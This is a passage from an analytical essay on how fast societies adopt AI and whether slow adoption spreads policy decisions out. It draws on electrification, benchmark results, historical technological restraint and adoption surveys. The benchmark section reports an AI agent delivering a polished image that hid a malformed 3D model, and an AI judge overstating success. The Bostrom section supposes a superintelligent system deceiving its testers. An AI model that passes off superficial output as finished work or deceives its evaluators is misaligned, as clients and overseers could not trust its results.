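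Electrification gives good reason to expect a delay in adopting AI, but it is a poor guide to the length of that delay because some of its causes apply less well to AI. A firm can use AI over its existing internet connection, without waiting for a power station or a new building. It still has to work out how to reorganise itself, which took factory owners decades of experiment, but AI may be able to help with that in a way electric motors couldn't. *Lab vs. Life* raises the related possibility that AI might adapt itself to existing jobs.

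The timing of the productivity gains from electrification also complicates the claim that slow adoption spreads change out. Electric drive took more than forty years to become standard, but productivity growth then sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups within the same decade. Factory owners had waited for many of the same things, such as cheap power and suitable machines, so they switched at about the same time. If firms adopting AI are waiting for the same few obstacles to clear, their decisions could also bunch together after a delay.

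### Why the speed of invention might not matter

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue centrally that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it rather than when they develop it. A long chain of events links a gain in capability to an effect on society, and people can intervene at many points along it, so they can worry less about how fast capabilities grow. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would hold even if AI systems learned to improve themselves, because many of the limits on what AI can do, such as the length of a drug trial, lie outside the system.

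If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the crowding argument fails at the step from inventions to decisions. Suppose AI produces a fraud detector, a new drug and a new way to run courts in the same year. The crowding argument implies that governments will soon face three decisions at once. But suppose the detector takes three years to come into serious use, the drug twelve and the court system thirty. If each decision falls due only when people start to rely on the invention, the three decisions are spread over 27 years, and governments can learn from the first before they make the last. The decisions spread out because sectors adopt at different speeds, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If every sector took twenty years, governments would still face all three decisions at once, but twenty years later.

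Waiting might also lead to better decisions, because the social effects of AI are harder to predict than its capabilities. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published a forecast of AI progress up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that its technical predictions were remarkably accurate, while its predictions about society were mostly wrong in direction, which Kokotajlo has acknowledged. Many people also expected AI to manipulate elections, which had not happened by September 2025. Few expected that chatbots which flatter their users would feed some people's delusions, so a legislature that acted early would probably have prepared for election manipulation instead.

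However, AI can be deployed without being widely adopted, as when a company uses an unreleased model for its own AI research or a terrorist uses AI to help make a pathogen. Narayanan and Kapoor want to defend against such misuse at the points where attackers need something from the outside world, for example when they buy biological materials. That may be the right place, but someone has to build those defences before the first attack.

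### From slow institutions to reformed ones

By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had shifted their emphasis. In a statement with Rishi Bommasani launching a new research organisation, they still expected human and organisational change to set the pace. But in 2025 they had written that keeping control of AI "does not require drastic policy interventions", whereas Kapoor and colleagues now write that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change". The two claims are compatible, because the first is about controlling AI and the second is about adapting to it, but the second would require governments to do much more.

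Kapoor and colleagues take a position between people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who want AI to fit existing professions and rules. In medicine, the optimists expect AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly, while sceptics reply that clinical trials take years, however fast AI discovers drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials cause delays but want to find ways to reduce them, for example by testing drugs in computer simulations.

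The pace of adoption is partly a policy choice. Slow institutions give a society time to decide, but they also delay the benefits. If a government shortens drug trials, patients get new medicines sooner, but officials have less time between decisions about prices or safety. The government also has to decide on the reform early, because rebuilding a regulator can take years. A health ministry that waits until AI has produced thousands of promising drugs will have to assess them with the regulator it already has.

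The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi also reject the idea of a single moment at which AI transforms everything. Their *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, treats large language models as a social technology, a systematic way of reorganising relationships among people. Markets, bureaucracies and democracy are older examples. Someone who asks a model for advice is drawing on the many people who wrote its training text, even though the exchange feels like a conversation with a machine. Farrell and Shalizi expect the effects to depend on how the models collide with existing institutions. They think that nobody can predict the result but that researchers can study it as it happens.

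Farrell and Shalizi argue that the "Singularity", the sudden transformation of human life that science fiction writers imagined, began with the Industrial Revolution two centuries ago, and that AI belongs to a later stage of the same process. This supports the expectation of slow change, but it isn't very reassuring, because the Industrial Revolution took generations and still brought enormous shocks. Farrell and Shalizi also focus on language models and say little about scientific AI, such as systems for studying protein folding, though several of MacAskill and Moorhouse's grand challenges, including engineered pathogens and industry in space, would come from science.

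### Testing the reliability gap

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a "capability-reliability gap" had been a major barrier to useful AI agents, which could often do a task but couldn't be trusted to do it every time. They also argued that benchmarks hid the problem. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam tests memorised law more than the judgement lawyers need. They wanted tests in which professionals tried AI on realistic work.

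*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

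Some of the increase came from better test conditions. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. But firms can use the same methods, so the gain applies to them too. A sixfold rise in less than a year makes a decades-long barrier seem unlikely, at least for work that a client can hand over as a separate project.

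But the index measures how often agents succeed, and a client also needs to know which results to trust. Even Fable 5 fell short of the professional on more than four-fifths of the projects, and failures can be hard to spot. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but the 3D model it was supposed to be based on was crude and malformed. Only someone who opened the 3D model would have noticed. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety built to replace the human judges credited GPT-5.5 with success on 17.9% of projects, when the true figure was 6.3%.

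The Center also found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. They took minutes to finish some work that would take a person hours, but failed at tasks that a skilled person can do quickly, such as transcribing music. A firm can't assume that an agent that can do a long job can also do a shorter one, so it has to test the agent on each kind of work.

The index is also a poor test of the organisational limits described in the 2025 essay. Each freelance project comes with a written brief and the necessary files, so the client has already written down much of the tacit knowledge. Nobody has to change a firm's routines or get a regulator's approval. The rising scores weaken the argument from unreliable agents but have little effect on the arguments from organisations, regulation and human trials.

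### What would make AI abnormal

Narayanan and Kapoor have also said what would prove them wrong. Later in 2025 they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the essay's first draft. The essay defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. They all agreed that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, "things would not be normal at all".

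The concession follows from the argument about tasks. People keep their place in the economy by moving to new work when machines take over their old jobs. Strong AGI would, by definition, learn the new work better than they could. It would also meet the reliability standards that slow the adoption of weaker systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this to happen soon. In the joint essay, they predict that humans will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, while the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't produce such a system in a laboratory, because an AI needs long experience of the real world to become that adaptable and reliable. The *AI 2027* authors expect automated AI research to produce one much faster.

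In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their argument that adoption will be slow would hold however fast AI methods improved. That is true only if better methods can't produce strong AGI without years of use in the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse start by assuming AI that can do almost all the cognitive work of research, which is less than strong AGI but well on the way to it. So the two sides disagree about both how capable AI will become and how quickly people will adopt it.

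### Slow effects and early decisions

Some decisions about AI may have to come early even if its effects take decades, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't dispute this. Their 2025 essay recommends resilience, which means acting now so that a society can limit the damage from shocks it can't predict. It calls for systems to report AI failures, legal protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and early warning of new dangers. In the joint essay, both sides supported several of these measures. They also agreed that rapid AI progress in secret could be catastrophic and that governments should watch for it. Governments can do that only if they already have the necessary access and experts.

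Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. So their argument gives no reason to think that a state can put off deciding whose orders an automated army should obey. MacAskill and Moorhouse give this decision one of their clearest deadlines.

Slow adoption gives legislators a good reason to delay detailed rules for ordinary commercial uses. A law that classed all AI in insurance as high-risk would put software that reads scanned forms in the same category as software that denies claims. Legislators who wait can see which tasks cause harm, but they can also wait too long. Narayanan and Kapoor say regulators have been slow to act on social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm, and they consider slow regulation a problem even if the spread of AI never speeds up.

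Electrification also involved early decisions. In the years before the productivity surge, American utilities largely escaped regulation by town governments, and investors put money into holding companies that controlled regional power networks. David and Wright count these political changes among the causes of cheaper electricity, which helped spread electric drive through factories in the 1920s. By the time most manufacturers had reorganised around electric power, politicians and investors had already shaped who would control the supply.

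## The case that societies can choose not to deploy

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI's inventions to change the world quickly, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the change to be slow. Both forecasts apply only to inventions that people use, and societies can choose not to use one, as they have with supersonic airliners over American cities and with human cloning. If societies can do the same with what AI makes possible, they have some control over when they must make their big decisions.

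### What the completion conjecture covers

People who call restraint futile often assume that someone will eventually build anything that can be built. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a careful version, the technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A possible technology is one that physical laws and material constraints allow.

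The conjecture includes no timeline. Bostrom argues that funding affects which capabilities arrive first, but not which ones eventually arrive, because a neglected technology gets easier to develop as instruments and knowledge improve in other fields, until a tiny effort is enough. He says the conjecture could be false even if research continues. Some capability might be too difficult to reach with any amount of effort, or people might never develop a technology that they could.

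The conjecture concerns only what humanity will be able to do, and Bostrom points out that obtaining a capability doesn't imply that anyone will use it. So a person can accept the conjecture and still expect societies to choose not to use some of those capabilities.

The conjecture is a bigger problem for people who want to stop a technology before it exists. If the forbidden work gets easier every year, enforcers have to catch smaller and smaller projects, and rapid AI progress would speed this up. After a decade of very fast research, a graduate student with a good AI model might be able to break a ban that only a national laboratory could break today.

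### Valuable technologies that people left alone

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that it is ordinary for societies to hold back a technology. She lists technologies that probably had great economic value but that people seem to have slowed drastically because of worries about safety or ethics. Her examples include fracking, genetically modified food and a lot of medical research. For instance, the US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

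Grace also thinks the economic pressure to develop technologies is weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year around that time. But people had neglected penicillin rather than decided against it, and once researchers showed that it worked, governments paid for mass production within a few years.

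Grace thinks restraint doesn't need a world government either. Stigma, professional habits and separate national rules can all lead people to the same choice, and countries with different cultures have often ended up similarly cautious.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases that meet a stricter test, in which someone had good reason to expect a large gain from a technology but gave it up out of concern for harm to other people. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three case studies by the researcher Jeffrey Heninger, including one on human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought Covid vaccines more than a month sooner, but researchers ran the first one only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Officials had little reason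 to hurry, because the public blames regulators for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good.

Another of the studies is about geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. Scientists and campaigners have stopped even small experiments, partly by arguing that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, which is hard to show without experiments. Such restraint can weaken quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on the subject, the number of papers about it rose more than twentyfold in two years. It is also unclear how much temptation anyone has resisted so far, because geoengineering would work within months or years and most of the damage from warming is still to come, so governments lose little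 by waiting.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has looked more widely for cases of restraint. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) includes 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which they abandoned. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas also keeps a longer list of about 160 possible cases, many of which still need investigation.

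Maas finds that moral concern or fear of the risks drove only a few of these decisions. More often, officials fought among themselves, or thought the project would cost too much or wouldn't work. Some of the explanations are also doubtful. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time could explain it just as well. But any such list probably misses many cases, because people forget the weapons plans that states dropped.

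### Refusing to develop, refusing to deploy and delaying

These examples mix different kinds of refusal. A society can refuse to develop a technology, so that nobody has the capability. It can also refuse to deploy a capability that exists, or delay deployment until some condition is met, such as proof of safety.

Refusing to develop a technology works only if everyone able to build it holds back, because one success gives at least one group the capability and shows the others that it is possible. A country can refuse to deploy the technology within its borders whatever its neighbours do, though it may still suffer from what they do. People give up less by delaying a technology than by renouncing it permanently, but someone has to decide what would end the delay.

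Refusing to deploy a technology can also slow its development. Builders normally learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. According to AI Impacts, nuclear power plants followed this pattern until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so builders learned less. AI Impacts is unsure how far this applies to AI, because developers may be able to make systems much more dangerous with little public use.

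### Supersonic flight over land

Aircraft flying faster than sound create shock waves that people on the ground hear as a loud boom. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying that fast over the country without special permission. Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, had already flown but not yet carried paying passengers. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency banned the speed itself because researchers could not say how much boom people could tolerate. But it thought aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and it allowed test flights partly so that manufacturers could demonstrate this.

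The ban was therefore a conditional delay, and it lasted more than fifty years. In June 2025 the White House's executive order *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* told the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days. The agency took more than a year to propose a rule, which would allow supersonic flight if the boom's pressure at the surface stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde. In August 2026 the rule was still a proposal and a related bill was before Congress, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The executive order requires a final noise standard by June 2027.

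The FAA says that better technology has made the ban on supersonic flight over the United States unnecessary, though it also cites commercial interest and a wish for the country to lead the industry. The ban probably slowed the development of that technology. It limited speed rather than noise, so a manufacturer that built a quiet supersonic airliner still couldn't have sold it for routes across America.

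### Civil nuclear power

Many countries could have built far more nuclear power stations than they did. In 1964 a Californian utility cancelled a plant at Bodega Bay after local opposition. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy soon closed its remaining reactors. Germany decided on its final phase-out in 2011, after Fukushima, and shut its last three reactors in April 2023. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the value that such countries gave up at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.

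Memorable accidents and national politics sustained these refusals. The United States never banned nuclear power, but AI Impacts estimates that safety regulation there raised the cost of building a plant tenfold. France, which borders Italy and Germany, built dozens of reactors. More recently, worries about energy prices and supply have weakened some refusals. In 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed a 2003 phase-out law, and Italy's government approved a bill to allow reactors again. Germany has begun to dismantle its plants, so reversing its decision would now be much more expensive.

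### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

Scottish researchers announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned the use of cloning to make babies, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning. The United States has never passed a federal ban. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced good evidence of a cloned human being.

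Societies have refused to clone people, but human cloning was never a finished technology. Chinese scientists reported cloned monkeys in 2018, so it may be possible in humans, though most cloned embryos die and some surviving animals are unhealthy. A doctor who tried it would be risking a child's health for a service that few people want. Nobody knows whether societies would still refuse if cloning became safe.

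Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants would inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Many countries already prohibited the practice. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it.

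Grace counts genetic modification of humans as a strong example of restraint, because it might give a country a competitive advantage but hardly anyone pursues it. That restraint is now under more pressure. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two partner organisations called for a ten-year moratorium, and later that year Preventive, a start-up in San Francisco, announced about $30 million to research whether doctors could do it safely. Preventive and the organisations agree that it is not yet safe, so a successful safety programme would remove the most widely supported reason for restraint.

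### Mirror-image bacteria

Proteins and DNA could each exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Human immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that normally attack bacteria could not infect it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists had hoped to make such bacteria. The group asked researchers not to create them, and funders not to fund the work, unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe. They thought the ability to make mirror bacteria was at least ten years away.

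This refusal to develop is only two years old, and scientists have given up little so far. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make many of them without a living mirror cell. It is harder to decide which earlier steps to give up. In 2025 scientists disagreed about whether to build a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machine that makes proteins in cells. It would help with drug research but also bring scientists closer to making a mirror bacterium. If AI speeds up biology, they may have much less than ten years to settle this.

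### Reaching superintelligence and then pausing

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also works out when delaying deployment might be worthwhile, based on which launch date would be best for people alive today. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Surgeons may get better while the patient waits, but the patient may die first.

In the simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching immediately raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, since a 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 42 years.

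The next model adds safety research, which lowers the risk over time. The best delay, in years, is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

Here *p*₀ is the chance of catastrophe at an immediate launch, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly risk of death is *m*₀ now (1 in 40) and *m*₁ after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. With an initial risk of 50%, the best delay in the model is about nine years if safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, and less than two years if it cuts the risk by 90% a year. If safety work cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, because people would die waiting for very little extra safety.

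Bostrom then assumes that safety research speeds up once the capability exists, because researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work, instead of studying only weaker systems. He assumes very fast progress for the first weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. Under a wide range of assumptions, the best pause after the capability arrives lasts months or a few years. In some scenarios, it is also better to speed up development beforehand, to reach the period of fast safety progress sooner.

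In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and it counts only the interests of people who already exist. In 2003, Bostrom argued that if future generations count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction.

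The case for hurrying first and pausing later depends on a burst of safety progress that Bostrom assumes but doesn't measure. If a superintelligent system could deceive its testers, they might learn much less from access to it than he assumes. Developers would then have rushed through the years when they could still study weaker systems safely.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Research might move to less careful countries or into military programmes, and a temporary halt might become permanent. Such a pause would also have to start quickly. The most productive stage lasts only weeks or months, so a developer that spent three months arguing about who could order a pause might miss most of that stage. The developer or its government would need to decide in advance which tests to use, who may stop the launch and who may restart it.

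### Whether restraint held only where it was cheap

People may have refused these technologies because they had little to lose. Airlines that couldn't fly supersonically over America had ordinary jets. Infertile couples can use IVF with donated eggs or sperm, and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened. Italy gave up its reactors but kept buying electricity from France, much of it nuclear. These cases don't show what a society would do if a technology were extremely valuable and had no substitute.

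Nuclear power and challenge trials are the best counterexamples to this objection, because societies gave up large benefits. But most of those benefits would have gone to the public. No energy company earns much from cleaner air, and a drug company might not have sold many more vaccines by finishing a month earlier. AI Impacts says that uncertainty about who would have gained is the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. It expects AI companies to capture more of the value they create, and cites Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI.

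Maas gives further reasons to expect restraint to be harder with AI. States found it easier to drop projects that needed many years of work before they produced anything useful, or that a single institution controlled. AI developers can sell each model while they work on the next, and many companies are developing AI at once.

These are good reasons to doubt that countries would give up AI altogether, but weaker reasons to doubt that they would refuse a particular use. A country can let AI translate court documents and search old cases while leaving sentencing to human judges. It would lose only the extra benefit of replacing the judges, which might be small. Several of MacAskill and Moorhouse's grand challenges involve choices like this. Few governments would lose much in the next few years by refusing to give AI systems the vote, though a government whose rival was building an automated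 army would find it much harder to refuse to build its own.

### Refusing in time

Refusing a technology is also a decision, and governments sometimes have to make it quickly. In November 2001 the High Court in London ruled that Britain's law on embryo research did not cover cloned embryos, so nothing in that law stopped a doctor from trying to clone a baby. An Italian fertility specialist had said he wanted to try. Parliament passed a ban in less than three weeks. It could act that fast partly because almost everyone agreed on a ban and nobody had a cloning business to protect.

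Refusing a technology is often easier before a society depends on it. When the FAA banned supersonic flight over land, no American airline had a supersonic fleet to ground. Germany decided to give up nuclear power after coming to depend on it, and took twelve years to close its remaining reactors. A refusal can also fail without effective enforcement. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 said it would be irresponsible to go ahead with heritable gene editing, but China added specific criminal penalties only after girls had been born from He Jiankui's experiment with changes to their DNA that no law could undo.

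If AI produced many new capabilities within a few years, a government that wanted to refuse some of them would have to assess each one and write rules in time. It could save time by banning the use of any new product until a regulator approves it, as most countries already do for medicines. That one rule would cover inventions nobody has thought of yet, and developers would have to wait while the regulator decided. But it would not cover an AI company's use of new models inside its own laboratory unless legislators had extended it to that use.

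## How long adoption takes, and whether delay spreads decisions out

A government has more time to refuse an invention, or to set terms for its use, if people adopt it slowly. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI's effects will take decades, governments may still face many decisions at once, because slow adoption separates decisions only where inventions spread at different speeds. How far apart the decisions fall depends on how large those differences are.

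### Arrival plus lag

A small model makes this clearer. Suppose a decision falls due when people start to rely on an invention, leaving aside for now the decisions that come earlier. Its date is

$$d = c + L$$

where *c* is the date the capability arrives and *L* is its adoption lag. Suppose also that capabilities arrive evenly over *T* years, and that an invention's lag has nothing to do with its arrival date. The variance of the decision dates is then

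$$\mathrm{Var}(d) = \frac{T^2}{12} + \mathrm{Var}(L)$$

The first term comes from the spread of arrivals and the second from the differences between lags. The square root of the total is the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical decision falls from the average date.

If 100 inventions arrive over a century and their adoption lags have a standard deviation of 15 years, the decision dates have a standard deviation of 32.5 years. If AI brings the same inventions within ten years but doesn't change the lags, the standard deviation of the decision dates falls to 15.3 years. Inventions then arrive ten times as fast, but decisions are only about twice as bunched. If AI also reduces the standard deviation of the lags to 3 years, decisions are almost eight times as bunched as in the original case. The last column of the table assumes that the lags follow a bell curve.

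| Years over which inventions arrive | Standard deviation of lags (years) | Standard deviation of decision dates (years) | Decisions in the busiest year, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 32.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 15 | 15.3 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 3 | 4.2 | 9 |

The formula does not include the average lag, because a delay common to every invention postpones the decisions without spreading them out. A government could still use the extra notice to prepare.

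If lags do depend on arrival dates, contrary to the assumption, decisions could bunch together more. One obstacle may hold up many inventions and then clear for all of them, as happened when factory owners got cheap power in the 1920s. Later inventions may also spread faster because AI has become better at helping people use them. For example, an invention that arrives in year one with a twelve-year lag and one that arrives in year nine with a four-year lag both come into use in year thirteen.

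If a drug regulator can assess fifty drugs a year and receives five hundred, congestion spreads the approvals out over a decade. That lowers the number of decisions each year, but only because the regulator can't keep up, which is the problem MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

### What two centuries of adoption show

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) contains the best-known estimates of how long countries take to adopt new technologies. It covers 15 technologies in 166 countries, from steamships and railways to the internet. On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, or 45 years in the published version (Comin and Hobijn, 2010). The lags had a standard deviation of 39 years in the 2008 version. With that figure in the model, squeezing a century of inventions into a decade would reduce the standard deviation of the decision dates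 only from 48.5 to 39.1 years, so fast AI progress would do little to bring the decisions closer together.

But 39 years is the wrong figure to use, because it mixes rich countries with poor ones and steamships with mobile phones. A government makes decisions for one country about inventions that arrive at around the same time. Comin and Hobijn attribute 54% of the variance to differences between technologies and 18% to differences between countries. Much of the difference between technologies comes from when they were invented. On average, a technology invented ten years later than another reached countries 4.3 years faster, and this trend was about as steep before 1950 as after.

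*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), by economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, extends this work to 31 technologies. It finds an average lag of 41 years, ranging from 117 years for mechanical spindles to 2 years for 4G mobile networks. Calculated from the paper's average for each technology, the standard deviation of lags is about 25 years for technologies invented before 1950 and about 14 years for later ones. Most of the variation among the later technologies comes from solar power (a lag of 56 years), electric vehicles (37) and wind power (23), and without those three the standard deviation is only about 5 years.

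The last two figures have very different implications for AI. Squeezing a century of inventions into a decade makes decisions a little more than twice as bunched if lags vary by 14 years, but about five times as bunched if they vary by 5. Adoption lags therefore spread decisions out more if AI's inventions are a mixture of software and heavy equipment than if they all spread like mobile phones. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a mixture, from persuasive chatbots to industry in space.

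The 14-year figure is probably too high, because Fink and colleagues start counting at different stages of development. They date solar power from a cell made at Bell Labs in 1954, and electric vehicles from a prototype that General Motors showed in 1973, but they date mobile networks from their first commercial launch, after development had ended. They also count people within reach of a mobile signal, even if they don't own a phone. And because the data end in 2023, a network launched in 2009 could not have shown a thirty-year lag. Each of these factors makes the adoption of mobile networks look faster than it would if measured the same way as solar power.

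A different bias makes adoption lags look too similar. Fink and colleagues, like Comin and Hobijn before them, study technologies that eventually spread through both rich and poor countries. A technology that most societies refused, such as supersonic passenger flight over land, has no lag to measure, so these studies leave it out. Counting refusals as very long lags would make decisions about use look more spread out.

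Both studies also date adoption from when a country begins to use a technology, a date inferred from how that use later grew. Decisions that arise only once most people rely on the technology would come later than this. So the historical record supports long and varied lags for equipment, and shorter, more similar ones for digital services. It doesn't show which pattern most AI inventions will follow.

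### How fast people and firms are taking up AI

Since 2024 the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI. In August 2026, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, 60.8% of these adults used it and 40.5% of workers used it for their jobs. But workers used it in only 5.3% of all work hours, and estimated that it saved them 2.1% of total work hours.

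The share of work hours assisted by AI has grown unevenly, from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* The lower figure for August may be a blip. At the pace seen up to the spring, AI would assist half of all work hours in about 35 years if the share kept growing by the same number of percentage points each year, or in about eight years if it kept growing by the same proportion. Two years of noisy data aren't enough to tell which path adoption is on. The first would prove Narayanan and Kapoor right, while the second would put most of the change within a single decade.

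The tracker also reports that generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time personal computers took. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot, and that the comparison doesn't account for how many hours people use each. A clerk who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user, and so does a programmer who works with one all day. They think generative AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer when adoption is measured by hours of use.

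For the model, differences between jobs matter more than the average. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) breaks down the same survey by occupation and task. About 87% of computer and information research scientists use AI at work, compared with 10% of licensed practical nurses. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by most of the people who perform them.

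AI's capabilities explain only part of this pattern. Based on the tasks in the job, researchers would predict that 61% of medical secretaries use AI, but only 17% do. They handle private records, and errors in some medical work have serious consequences. In contrast, almost half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, about twice the predicted share. Equitable Growth suggests that workers who are free to choose how they do their jobs find uses that the predictions miss. Adoption lags may therefore differ a great deal even between jobs that AI could help with equally.

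Surveys of firms are harder to interpret. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 about 18% of American firms used AI, according to the Census Bureau, while about 41% of workers did, according to a survey by Bick and colleagues. A third survey, of senior leaders with answers weighted by employment, found 78%. TechInformed attributes the gap between 18% and 78% to firm size. Firms with at least 250 employees adopt AI earlier, and they employ 56% of workers despite making up only 0.9% of firms.

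However, size accounts for only about a quarter of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 working paper published by the Census Bureau, weights the Bureau's survey answers by employment and still finds only 32%. The rest has to come from who answers and what they count as use. The Bureau asks whether a business used AI in the past two weeks. A senior executive asked more generally might think of any trial anywhere in the company.

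The Bureau's survey is more useful for following the trend, as long as the question stays the same. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then widened the question from use in producing goods or services to use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. On the new wording, it rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart by the consultancy Kent Applied. That was slightly faster than firms had expected. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) records that in the six months to May, between 20% and 23% of firms thought they would be using AI six months later.

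Comparisons may soon get harder again. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that since 19 October the Bureau has asked firms about their use of "Super Intelligence", because an executive order renamed artificial intelligence. Nobody yet knows whether the new wording will change firms' answers. Willison also calculates from the Bureau's data that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees now use AI.

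Britain shows the same combination of fast spread and light use. Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reports that the share of businesses using AI rose from 16% to 32% in a year. The 32% figure comes from 3,503 telephone interviews conducted between January and April, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). The Office for National Statistics, which surveys businesses with at least ten employees, found a rise from 12% to 35% in three years, according to The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026). But it also found that the average number of AI technologies per adopter rose only from 1.4 to 1.6. That number is a crude measure of depth, since a firm that extended one language model from a single team to every department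 would still have one technology.

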